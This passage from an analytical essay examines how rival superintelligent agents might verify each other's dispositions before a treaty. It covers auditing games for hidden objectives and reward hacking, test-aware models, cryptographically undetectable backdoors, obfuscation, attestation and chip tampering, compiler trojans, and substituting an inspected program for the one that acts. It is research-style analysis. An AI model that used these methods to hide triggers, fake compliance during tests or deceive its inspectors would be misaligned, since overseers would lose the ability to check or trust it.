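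An AI reading another network's weights can also mistake a guess for a finding. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of small language models trained on Python, romanised Japanese or English. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer correctly included the attention head that copies earlier text, but Claude also answered "English" every time it was asked for the training language. It correctly identified which of two models was sycophantic (prone to flattering or agreeing with users) 6 times out of 6. Astra had failed all 4 attempts at a similar task in the original study, though it succeeded once it could see the models' attention patterns on test prompts.

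Access to weights may matter less than the ability to calculate with them. Liu and Yang planted relationships in networks that predict deaths from a type of stroke. Astra could reliably find these relationships by reading the weights without tools when a network had 353 weights, but not when it had 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions. However, the planted relationships affected predictions on ordinary inputs, so well-chosen queries could reveal them. Queries would be much less useful for finding a hidden trigger.

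### Audits for a planted objective

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. In a well-known game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the trainers didn't intend. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not. This comparison doesn't show how much the weights would have helped without the training data.

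Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by using an AI auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which made 56 models in total. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In each run it could write up to 25,000 tokens, then had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

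| What the auditor could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
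| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best methods require only the ability to run the model and control its input. Tools for examining the model's internals helped with some of the easier models and made results worse on the hardest ones. The auditor often had good evidence but misread it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed activity related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor would probably make fewer mistakes like this, so the success rates are weak evidence of what a superintelligent inspector could achieve.

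The training method made a large difference to the success rate, which averaged 51.3 percent across all tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent for the hardest. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions.

Goyal and colleagues found that the value of access to a model's internals depends on what is being checked. Access to the internal layers was decisive for checking whether a company had reported a model's real answer or swapped in its answer to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. More computing power helped the detector catch kinds of lies it had not seen in training, but more access didn't always help.

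### From planted objectives to rivals

These audits were less adversarial than an arms inspection, because whoever trained the model was helping to test the auditors. The auditors also knew there was something to find. An auditor of B would have to consider that B may have no hidden plan, in which case all ten guesses would be false accusations.

The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while a goal that developed over all of training could be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. B could withhold or forge its training data. It could also work against the audit in ways its makers never thought of, whereas the test models only had some extra training against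 confessing.

Even a fairly good audit leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose half of all agents in B's position plan to betray A, and the audit catches 58 percent of them and never accuses an innocent agent. After a clean result, the chance that B is a traitor is 0.21/0.71, or about 30 percent. If the audit catches only 22.2 percent, its success rate on the hardest models, the chance is about 44 percent. Repeating the audit would help only if different runs tended to miss different traitors.

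### Running a copy in test scenarios

A could also test B without interpreting its weights, by running a copy of B in a simulated world where A has disarmed and seeing whether the copy attacks. This works with any architecture. B can test a copy of A in the same way.

The weakness is that the copy may realise it is being tested. Suppose first that it can't tell. A runs *k* tests for every real opportunity to betray, so B has a 1 in *k* + 1 chance of being in the real situation. Let *g* be what B gains from a real betrayal and *L* what it loses if a test exposes it. If B treats each run as a separate decision, betrayal pays only when *g* is greater than *kL*. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, *g* is 2 because B gets 5 instead of 3, and *L* is 2 because B gets 1 instead of 3, so two tests per real opportunity are enough to deter B. If B gained 1,000 points from destroying A,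 A would need at least 500.

None of this helps if B can recognise the real event, since it can then pass every test and attack later. Current models already pick up on clues that they are being tested. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. A superintelligent B would probably notice much subtler clues, so A would have to simulate the world convincingly enough to fool it. B could also decide in advance to attack only after seeing something that A lacks the resources to fake.

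Having B's weights might help A here, because A could compare B's internal activity in tests and in real events, look for neurons that respond only to tests, and switch off any it finds. This search is one of the fast ones in the table of circuit problems. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on changing the internal activity of test-aware models so that they act as if they were in real use. But A needs real events for comparison, and the one it cares about most, B facing a disarmed A, has never happened.

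### Whether minds will become legible

Agents produced by large-scale training may be as messy as brains. They may lack the compact designs and explicit goals that early writers on AI often imagined, which any equally capable agent could read. They may also differ from each other more than any two humans do. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge each other's intentions, but two AIs trained separately might have no comparable shared history. Superintelligent agents could therefore be worse than humans at earning each other's trust.

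The opposing view is that AIs won't stay messy. An agent that understands intelligence better than its human designers did could rebuild itself in a simpler form, and it would have a reason to do so if other agents made treaties only with those they could read. Early AIs would then be bad at making credible commitments, and their successors would be much better at it. Some optimists doubt that redesign is necessary, because an advanced AI may find it easier to examine a network than to hide an intention in one.

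Goworek and colleagues' experiments somewhat support the idea of redesign. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Astra set only about 4 percent of the weights, and the network's units acted as simple switches. Two AI models then translated the weights back into ordinary code without running the network, one in about four minutes and the other in about six. Both programs matched the network's move in all 49,189 positions tested. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, and nobody designed its parts to have separate functions.

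But a legible design can perform worse. A short program can play Breakout well by tracking the ball and moving under it, but there is no such simple method for recognising handwritten digits. The networks Astra wrote by hand got 50 percent of digits right on average, compared with 97 percent for a trained network of the same size. This probably exaggerates the loss, since Astra had to write the weights in a single reply without seeing any of the images. Still, many of the abilities a superintelligent agent depends on may also lack a simple method.

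Competition can also favour designs that are harder to read. In September 2026 the newsletter Last Week in AI covered reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in internal steps that never appear as text. Several safety researchers objected, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research feared that models would come to reason almost entirely this way. OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning remains legible. If AI companies accept less legible reasoning in exchange for better performance, AI powers that fear falling behind might do the same.

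B could make only part of itself legible by dividing its mind into modules and letting A inspect the ones that handle treaties. But modules that look harmless separately might do harm together, and the parts of an effective mind may depend on each other too much for separate inspection to reveal this. Like an inspection, a redesign is worthwhile only if B loses less from it than it gains from the treaty. Agents are therefore most likely to make themselves legible if they expect many valuable treaties and are secure enough to give up some performance.

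### Inspectors of different designs and abilities

An unfamiliar architecture may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave Astra small networks built from sine and triangle waves, which engineers rarely use, and it solved all 15 problems. Two inspectors may still agree on what a network does but not on the mechanism behind it. Astra, in work by Takehi and colleagues, and Claude, in work by Kundu, both repaired a small language model that kept repeating itself until it ran out of space. Astra removed a pattern in the middle layers, while Claude changed only the output stage. Both repairs greatly improved the model's mathematics scores.

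Differences in ability are more serious. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested models on nine problems about constructed networks. All five commercial models solved every problem, while three open-weight models solved 3 of their 27 attempts in total. A weak inspector may also fail to notice that it is guessing. When Goworek and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro game-playing networks with shuffled weights, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, typically with 80 percent confidence.

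If B is much more capable than A, B may be able to read A while A can't read B. A then has no good reason to disarm, so B also loses the treaty. B could make up for some of the difference by building something that A can read, because reading a clear design takes less ability than creating it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that can't write a strong Breakout network, correctly translated Astra's network into code.

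Nobody knows how much more capable an inspector would have to be to read a mind that wasn't built to be read. Biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of its behaviour, so even a huge advantage in intelligence might not be enough. But A would have more information about B than biologists have about the worm, because their map doesn't include the exact strengths of the connections between neurons, whereas A would have all of B's weights and could run the network.

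A and B could also get help from others. If A can read C because they share a design, and C trusts B because of a long shared history, C could vouch for B. Or A and B could together build a much larger system whose only job is to examine them both and report what it finds. It wouldn't need the power to punish anyone, so the world could remain multipolar. But it would have to stay well ahead of both as they improved, which would use up some of what they gain from the treaty.

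## Dispositions hidden from an inspector

Training makes networks hard to read without anyone intending it, but B could also hide something on purpose. Suppose B keeps the treaty on every input except one 256-bit string, which makes it attack. Security researchers call a hidden trigger like this a *backdoor*. There are 2<sup>256</sup> such strings, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, so if A tests 10<sup>30</sup> of them at random, its chance of finding the trigger is about 10<sup>−47</sup>. Running those tests at 10<sup>18</sup> per second would take more than 30,000 years. A trillion times as many tests would raise the chance only to about 10<sup>−35</sup>.

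A therefore has to study the program itself. Cryptographers have found several cases in which even that fails, though most of these results assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

### What testing cannot reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

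"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. An inspector who can only query the original and altered models has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. The altered model is just as accurate as the original, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

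Catching one trigger doesn't help much either. An inspector who has seen many working triggers still can't produce a new one, so if A blocks each trigger it catches, B can keep making others.

When B passes such a test, A learns nothing about whether B has a trigger of this kind. If half of all agents in B's position have one, so do half of those that pass. By contrast, a clean audit in the previous section made it less likely that B was a traitor.

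### What the weights cannot reveal

In a second result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that full access to B's program isn't always enough for A to find a hidden password, though A could easily find one written plainly in the code. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws random numbers and then fits the rest of the network to the data. A dishonest trainer can tamper with only the random numbers and otherwise follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data.

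Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the inspector has no efficient way to tell the tampered network from one that hasn't been tampered with. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) are hard. For the other kind, it assumes that it's hard to find a group of mutual acquaintances planted in a large random social network.

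These networks are much simpler than any agent that A is likely to meet. But the result shows that an inspector can have every number in a network, and know how each one came about, and still know no more about what the network will do.

### Whether unlimited computing power would help

An inspector with unlimited computing power could defeat both of those constructions. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described a case where even such an inspector fails at part of the job. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

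- The first layer has fixed random weights and turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

A dishonest trainer of such a network can use a secret to change any input noticeably while barely changing the network's response. This ability is more limited than a trigger for an attack, but it could matter in a treaty. If B had trained the network that A uses to compare pictures of B's factories, B could alter a picture noticeably while barely changing the network's output.

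With unlimited time, A could find out whether this network contains such a secret, and what it is, by trying every possibility, though no efficient method will work if lattice problems are hard. But no amount of computing can reliably tell A whether B planted the secret, because an honestly trained network of this type almost certainly contains such secrets too, unknown to its trainer. B is therefore hiding its own knowledge of the secret, and that knowledge is not in the weights.

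Bogdanov and colleagues use the *total variation distance* to measure how much the tampered and honest networks differ. It is 0 if the two kinds of network are equally likely to have any given set of weights and 1 if they never have the same weights. They prove that this distance is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and a slowly growing factor. If the distance were 0.03, the best possible test would be right 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

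They also tried to find planted secrets without the key. With 100 input numbers and 10 outputs from the first layer, the planted secret changed the layer's output by 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03, which is almost 200 million times larger. But these settings are more extreme than the theorem allows. An inspector with unlimited computing power could probably spot tampering in them, although this may still be infeasible in practice.

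Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the earlier lattice-based result, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Anyone without the key can fool that network at least as effectively as the trainer can, so what the trainer has hidden gives the trainer no special power. But they also cite a 2026 paper by Choudhary and colleagues that shows how to hide triggers in already trained image classifiers so that efficient inspectors can't find them, which brings these results closer to networks people use.

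### Obfuscation

B could try to get the same protection for any program by showing A the complete code in scrambled, or obfuscated, form. According to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), an obfuscated program must behave like the original, run about as efficiently, and be very hard to understand.

B would ideally want A to learn nothing from the obfuscated code that A couldn't learn from queries. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses programs that reveal a secret when given a program that behaves as they do. Anyone who has the code, however obfuscated, can run it on itself and read the secret, but someone limited to queries has no such program to use as input. The result does little to help A, because Barak and colleagues designed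 these programs for the proof, and it gives no general method for reading obfuscated code.

This proof doesn't rule out a weaker kind of obfuscation, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient inspector can tell which of the two an obfuscated program came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions. This property alone doesn't guarantee that a trigger stays hidden, because a program with a trigger behaves differently from one without it. The theorems about triggers therefore also assume that one-way functions exist.

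Kalavasis and colleagues suppose that all trainers obfuscate their networks before releasing them, for example to protect trade secrets or personal data. A dishonest trainer can then plant triggers in any network. An inspector with the full architecture and weights can't efficiently tell this network from an obfuscated one without triggers. As with the black-box result, seeing some triggers doesn't help the inspector make new ones. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by also assuming that messages can be hidden in ordinary-looking text.

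Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that constructions using this kind of obfuscation "remain far from practical". A superintelligent B might find a more efficient method. B could also obfuscate only the small part of its program that recognises the trigger, but A would then see scrambled code in an otherwise readable program and could ask what it was for.

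### Demanding readable designs and supervised training

A could refuse to deal with any agent that contains obfuscated code. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues would then no longer protect B, because it applies only when honest networks are obfuscated too. If B has good reasons for secrecy, it could protect its secrets with zero-knowledge proofs instead.

It's harder to say what counts as obfuscated. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like indistinguishability obfuscation, but find it much more plausible that it produces networks obfuscated in an informal sense. If A rejected everything it couldn't read, it would have to reject most networks trained today.

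A could also supervise the training. Both of the white-box results that don't need obfuscation depend on the trainer controlling the random numbers, so A should prevent B from choosing them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the inspector could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove it had drawn them fairly, or several servers could generate them together. A and B could do the last themselves. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have been exchanged, they reveal their numbers and add them, taking a remainder to keep the sum within the range. The result is random if either number was.

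B would then have to prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. Proving this takes considerably more computation than the training alone, and it works only if both sides agree on a procedure. The bank in the example had hired the company for its expertise and had no procedure of its own to check against. B also already exists, so A can't supervise the training that produced it. B would have to train a new system for the treaty while A watched.

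An attacker could also plant a trigger through the training data, but this is easier to guard against. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples, such as "this input is a trigger" and "this one is not". If training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a network that recognises triggers, an inspector with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and recover the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, training can't install it.

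Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the inspector both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

A normally has no examples of B's triggers before the attack, and Kaneko's result doesn't provide any. But a full record of the training would contain the examples that B used. More generally, Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger despite obfuscation. They prove that detection can be impossible, but in the construction they use, a defender who had one key from an earlier step could easily spot the trigger. An inspector who watches a network being made may therefore need much less ability than one who sees only the finished weights.

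### Removing a disposition without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to washing your hands without first checking for germs, a comparison they credit to Or Zamir.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs. Suppose the program works with remainders after division by 100, and A wants to know 7 + 5 but suspects that B has rigged that sum. A can do the following:

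1. Pick a random number, say 62.
2. Ask the program for 7 + 62, which is 69.
3. Ask it for 5 − 62, which is −57, or 43 as a remainder.
4. Ask it for 69 + 43, which is 112, or 12 as a remainder.

A gets the right answer without ever asking for 7 + 5. Each of the three questions looks random, so each answer is wrong about 15 percent of the time, and the final result is right at least 55 percent of the time. If A repeats this 1,001 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, it will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, however well B has hidden the faulty sums.

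The method works because the regular structure of addition lets A replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These are conditions on the task, so B can't undermine them by tampering with its own program. But no one knows how to turn "Should this reactor shut down?" into a set of random questions with the same answer. A could use the method to clean up a narrow component, such as one that converts sensor readings into temperatures, but would need another method for B's judgement.

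Two more general remedies are less reliable. A could add random noise to every input to try to destroy any trigger. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that this can work if A knows how large a change the trigger requires. But if B knows how much noise A will add, B can prepare a trigger that survives it. Enough noise to destroy every trigger might also make the network useless. A could also train the network a little further to try to disrupt the trigger, but the same paper shows how a trigger can survive this too.

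### Spotting a trigger when it arrives

A doesn't have to find the trigger in advance if it can recognise it on arrival. Christiano and colleagues study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

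The defender can learn a new function from a small sample of the given function's answers and check whether the two agree on the suspect input. If only one answer in a million has changed, a sample of 1,000 will contain no changed answers 99.9 percent of the time. The new function will then usually give the original answer on the trigger, which exposes the change. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

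A defender with unlimited computing power fails with probability roughly proportional to ε*d*, as long as ε*d* is small. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class includes every possible combination of answers. Functions from a more flexible class are therefore harder to defend, and a defender can cope with them only if the attacker changes fewer answers.

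A defender with limited computing power can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defence for programs in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Some readable designs allow a very quick defence. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and gives an answer at the end of each path. In a tree with 1,000 possible endings, a random input has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching an ending 40 or more questions deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and reject the input if it goes that deep. This defence doesn't carry over directly to other programs. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a trigger in which every part still receives ordinary-looking inputs, so nothing looks unusual until somebody rewrites the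 formula.

The game also favours the defender, because the trigger is random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a backdoor would be too easy for an attacker who could choose the trigger, and B can choose its own. They are interested in triggers mainly as an analogy for an AI that learns to behave well only while in training. Such an AI might arise without any attacker, and they doubt that defences based on learning would catch it, since learning would have produced it.

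B also has to get the trigger to the program. If A has a copy of everything B has stored, B must either keep the key somewhere else, perhaps with an accomplice or on a hidden machine, or wait for an event that will supply the trigger. A could make this harder by restricting what the program can receive. If the treaty program accepts only 40-bit messages and erases its memory after each one, it has about a trillion possible inputs. A could try them all in under 20 minutes at a billion tests per second, so no cryptography could hide a trigger among them. The rest of B's mind could still contain triggers, but they would do no harm if all B's dangerous actions had to pass through this program.

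### The state of the assumptions in December 2026

Most of these theorems assume that some problems can't be solved efficiently. Nobody has proved that such problems exist in the form cryptography requires, and AI systems have recently settled several related questions.

The best-known open question, still unresolved as of late November 2026, is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equals NP and the solving method is fast in practice, A could use it to search B's code for hidden triggers. For example, A could find out whether any 256-bit input makes the program attack within a million steps, because anyone can check a proposed trigger by running the program. P equalling NP would also rule out one-way functions. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at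 96 percent.

He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with *n*. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only when there are more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no computer could store such a problem. The result shows that an assumption can stand for 27 years and still be false. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the disproof doesn't show that P equals NP. None of the theorems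 about hidden triggers assumes the hypothesis.

Aaronson raised his estimate by a point after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the *permanent*, a certain sum of products of the numbers in a square table. Any formula-like procedure for computing it needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Neither this result nor a proof that P ≠ NP would show that cryptography is safe, because both concern the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to reverse in typical cases.

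AI has also been used to attack particular cryptographic systems. In July 2026, Anthropic published two results from its model Claude Mythos, which the cryptographer Matthew Green discusses in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). One was an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and HAWK's designers withdrew it. Halving the key strength of a scheme meant to take 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break would reduce the number of steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. The other result was an improved attack on a version of AES, a widely used cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than people use in practice.

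HAWK also relies on a lattice problem, though a newer one than those behind the hidden triggers. In the same month, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had never compromised a standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, so its failure doesn't contradict their claim about the past, but it makes the expectation look less safe. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), was more hopeful. He argued that AI attacks could give people real confidence in the problems that survive them, unless AI ends up undermining every problem.

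### What each side loses if an assumption fails

B could hide less if these assumptions failed, but many of A's own tools depend on them too.

| If this turns out to be false | What B can no longer rely on | What A can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Triggers that no efficient inspector can find | Digital signatures, hashes as fingerprints, and most practical zero-knowledge proofs |
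| Lattice problems are hard | The hidden triggers that depend on them, including those of Bogdanov and colleagues | Several signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible | The hidden triggers of Kalavasis and colleagues | Very little that is in use today |

If one-way functions didn't exist, A might be able to find the trigger in the program B showed, but could no longer trust a signature as evidence that B was running that program. The last row is the most favourable to A, because if obfuscation stayed impractical, B would lose its most general way of hiding things and A would lose very little.

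Some of A's checks don't depend on any of these assumptions. A can compare two complete files instead of their hashes, and it can still use the sum-check protocol. A could require two signatures on every message, from schemes based on unrelated problems, so that a forger would have to break both.

The attacks on HAWK and AES were public, but a superintelligent power that found a better one would have good reason to keep it secret. B could forge messages that A still trusts if only B can break the signature scheme, and A could find triggers that B still thinks are safe if only A can solve lattice problems. Each side would then have private information about which protections still work, and Fearon identified this kind of private information as one cause of war.

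## Whether the inspected agent is the one that acts

Even if A overcame every obstacle so far and knew exactly what the program it inspected would do, B could still let a different program run its factories. This is *substitution*, and it may take B little effort. B could train a second agent that sincerely wants the treaty to succeed, hand it over for inspection and stay in control itself. The second agent would pass every test by answering honestly.

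In research on program games, the rules guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that makes the move. Outside the game, an agent needs separate evidence of this. Nisan objected to *Proof of Collusion* on these grounds, since a proof about a program doesn't show that the program is the one that acts.

### Comparing answers

A could keep a copy of the inspected program, run it on the same inputs that B receives, and check whether the outputs match B's. Customers of AI companies have a similar problem, since a company could charge for a large model and secretly use a smaller one.

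One difficulty is that the same network may answer the same question differently each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six possible reasons. For example, the program may pick words at random, rounding errors may depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and some models' answers depend on which other questions they are processing at the time. Each has a fairly simple remedy, such as recording the random numbers or repeating a whole batch of questions, so exact replication seems feasible if B cooperates. The method in *DiFR* allows for small numerical differences and checks for larger ones. Access to the model's internal layers would also help, as it did when Goyal and colleagues tested for swapped answers.

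These checks are suited to catching a company that swaps models to save money, because the company sells the answers. But B could run the inspected program, pass on its answers for years, and ignore them on the day it attacks. Matching answers therefore show only that B can run the treaty program, not that the program controls B's actions.

### Attestation step by step

*Attestation* is evidence, usually signed by hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. Suppose the treaty program is meant to run on a computer in B's command centre. A typical check goes like this:

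1. **Measurement.** When the computer starts, a small program built into the chip computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up to the treaty program. The resulting record is called the measurement.
2. **Challenge.** A sends a new random number, so that B can't reuse an old reply.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a private key stored inside it.
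4. **Check.** A verifies the signature, confirms from the manufacturer's records that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the measurement with the hash of the program it inspected.

If everything matches, A has good evidence that a machine holding that key started that program. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that A doesn't need to know where the machine is. This helps if its location is a military secret, but it also gives B a way to cheat. B could run the inspected program on one computer, forward all of A's challenges to it, and run the factories with a different program on another computer.

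To prevent this, the factories and weapons would have to accept only commands signed with a key that the attested program holds and never reveals. The computer in the cupboard would then be in charge. But A would have to inspect the signature checks on every factory and weapon, as well as the computer, and make sure that nobody can bypass those checks.

The measurement also describes only the moment when the program started. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the hardware a new challenge every few seconds, which leaves B little time to tamper with it unnoticed.

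### What the signature depends on

Attestation makes trust in an agent's software depend on trust in the hardware running it. The chip's signature is good evidence of what software is running only if the private key exists nowhere outside the chip, the chip measures its software correctly, the manufacturer vouches only for genuine chips, and nobody can forge signatures or find two programs with the same hash.

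If B made the chip, B could have kept a copy of the key. B could then sign any measurement it liked on any machine, so the signature would be no better evidence than B's promise. If somebody else made the chip but B holds it, B can open it, probe its circuits, or try to work out the key from tiny changes in the chip's power use.

Ordinary attackers have often broken this kind of security. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features from Intel and AMD. Repairs can be expensive because manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in a chip's circuits once the chip is made. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

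Many newer AI chips offer *confidential computing*, which combines attestation with encryption that hides a program's data even from the machine's operator. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says this is probably good enough for commercial models, and expects it could let customers know exactly which model is answering them. But he warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by a country like the United States or China. A superintelligent agent with the chip in its own laboratory would presumably be a more dangerous attacker than either country.

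A could try to check the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Nobody knows how to show that two such chips are identical either. A would therefore have to destroy a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose B has 100,000 chips and has altered 1 percent of them. If A takes apart 300 at random and always recognises an altered chip, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per chip, this costs $9 million. But if B has altered only one chip, the same sample has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Harack and colleagues note that a single altered chip may be enough to compromise some systems, for instance by giving an outsider access to a whole group of chips.

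Older, simpler chips are easier to examine but slower. Their slowness would seriously handicap B's whole mind, but perhaps not a small treaty program that only approves or blocks commands. The parties could also manufacture such chips together. Another option is to run the treaty program on two machines, one made by A and one by B, and carry out a command only if both machines approve it. B's machine then can't authorise an attack alone, even if B has tampered with it. But either side could block the other's legitimate commands, so the parties would need a rule for disagreements.

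### Clean source code and a dishonest compiler

Even if the hardware is honest, A may be wrong about what the program does if it has read only the source code. People write source code, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into the instructions that a machine runs. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code:

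1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. The login program's source code looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler it is producing.
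3. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean. But if anyone uses the old compiler to build a new one from the clean code, the new compiler will contain both changes and will still add the secret password to the login program.

If B supplies both the source code of its treaty program and the compiler, A could read every line of the source and still miss a way to launch an attack that the compiler inserted. A can avoid this by inspecting the machine instructions, or by compiling the source code with its own compiler and requiring B to run the result. A should then expect the attestation to contain the hash of those instructions.

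The same trick can work at a lower level. Baker and colleagues point out that *firmware*, the basic software that starts a machine, helps measure itself, so malicious firmware could report the hash of legitimate firmware. They suggest physically scanning the memory that stores the firmware, ideally just the small part that runs first. The circuits below the firmware could also be built to give false reports. A has to keep checking lower levels until it reaches something it can examine physically or has made itself.

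### "This runs here" and "nothing else runs anywhere"

Attestation can support a positive claim, such as "this program is running on this machine". A treaty also needs a negative claim, that B has no other program anywhere that could break the agreement. Harack and colleagues write that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one it may have to provide a great deal of evidence of different kinds.

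Attestation cannot close this gap, because it covers only the machines that are inspected. Even if B had a million compliant machines, each with a valid signature, it could still deviate undetectably by using one hidden machine that controls a weapon.

Baker and colleagues divide the negative claim into two parts. The inspector has to confirm that nobody is secretly using the computers B has declared, and that B has no large undeclared computers. B needs to get past only one check and will choose the one it is more likely to beat, so improving the stronger check does little good.

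### Accounting for B's computing power

A can approach the first part by accounting for all of B's computing power. Suppose B declares 100 units of computing power and the treaty program needs 60. A then demands work that takes up the other 40, so that B has nothing left for a secret program.

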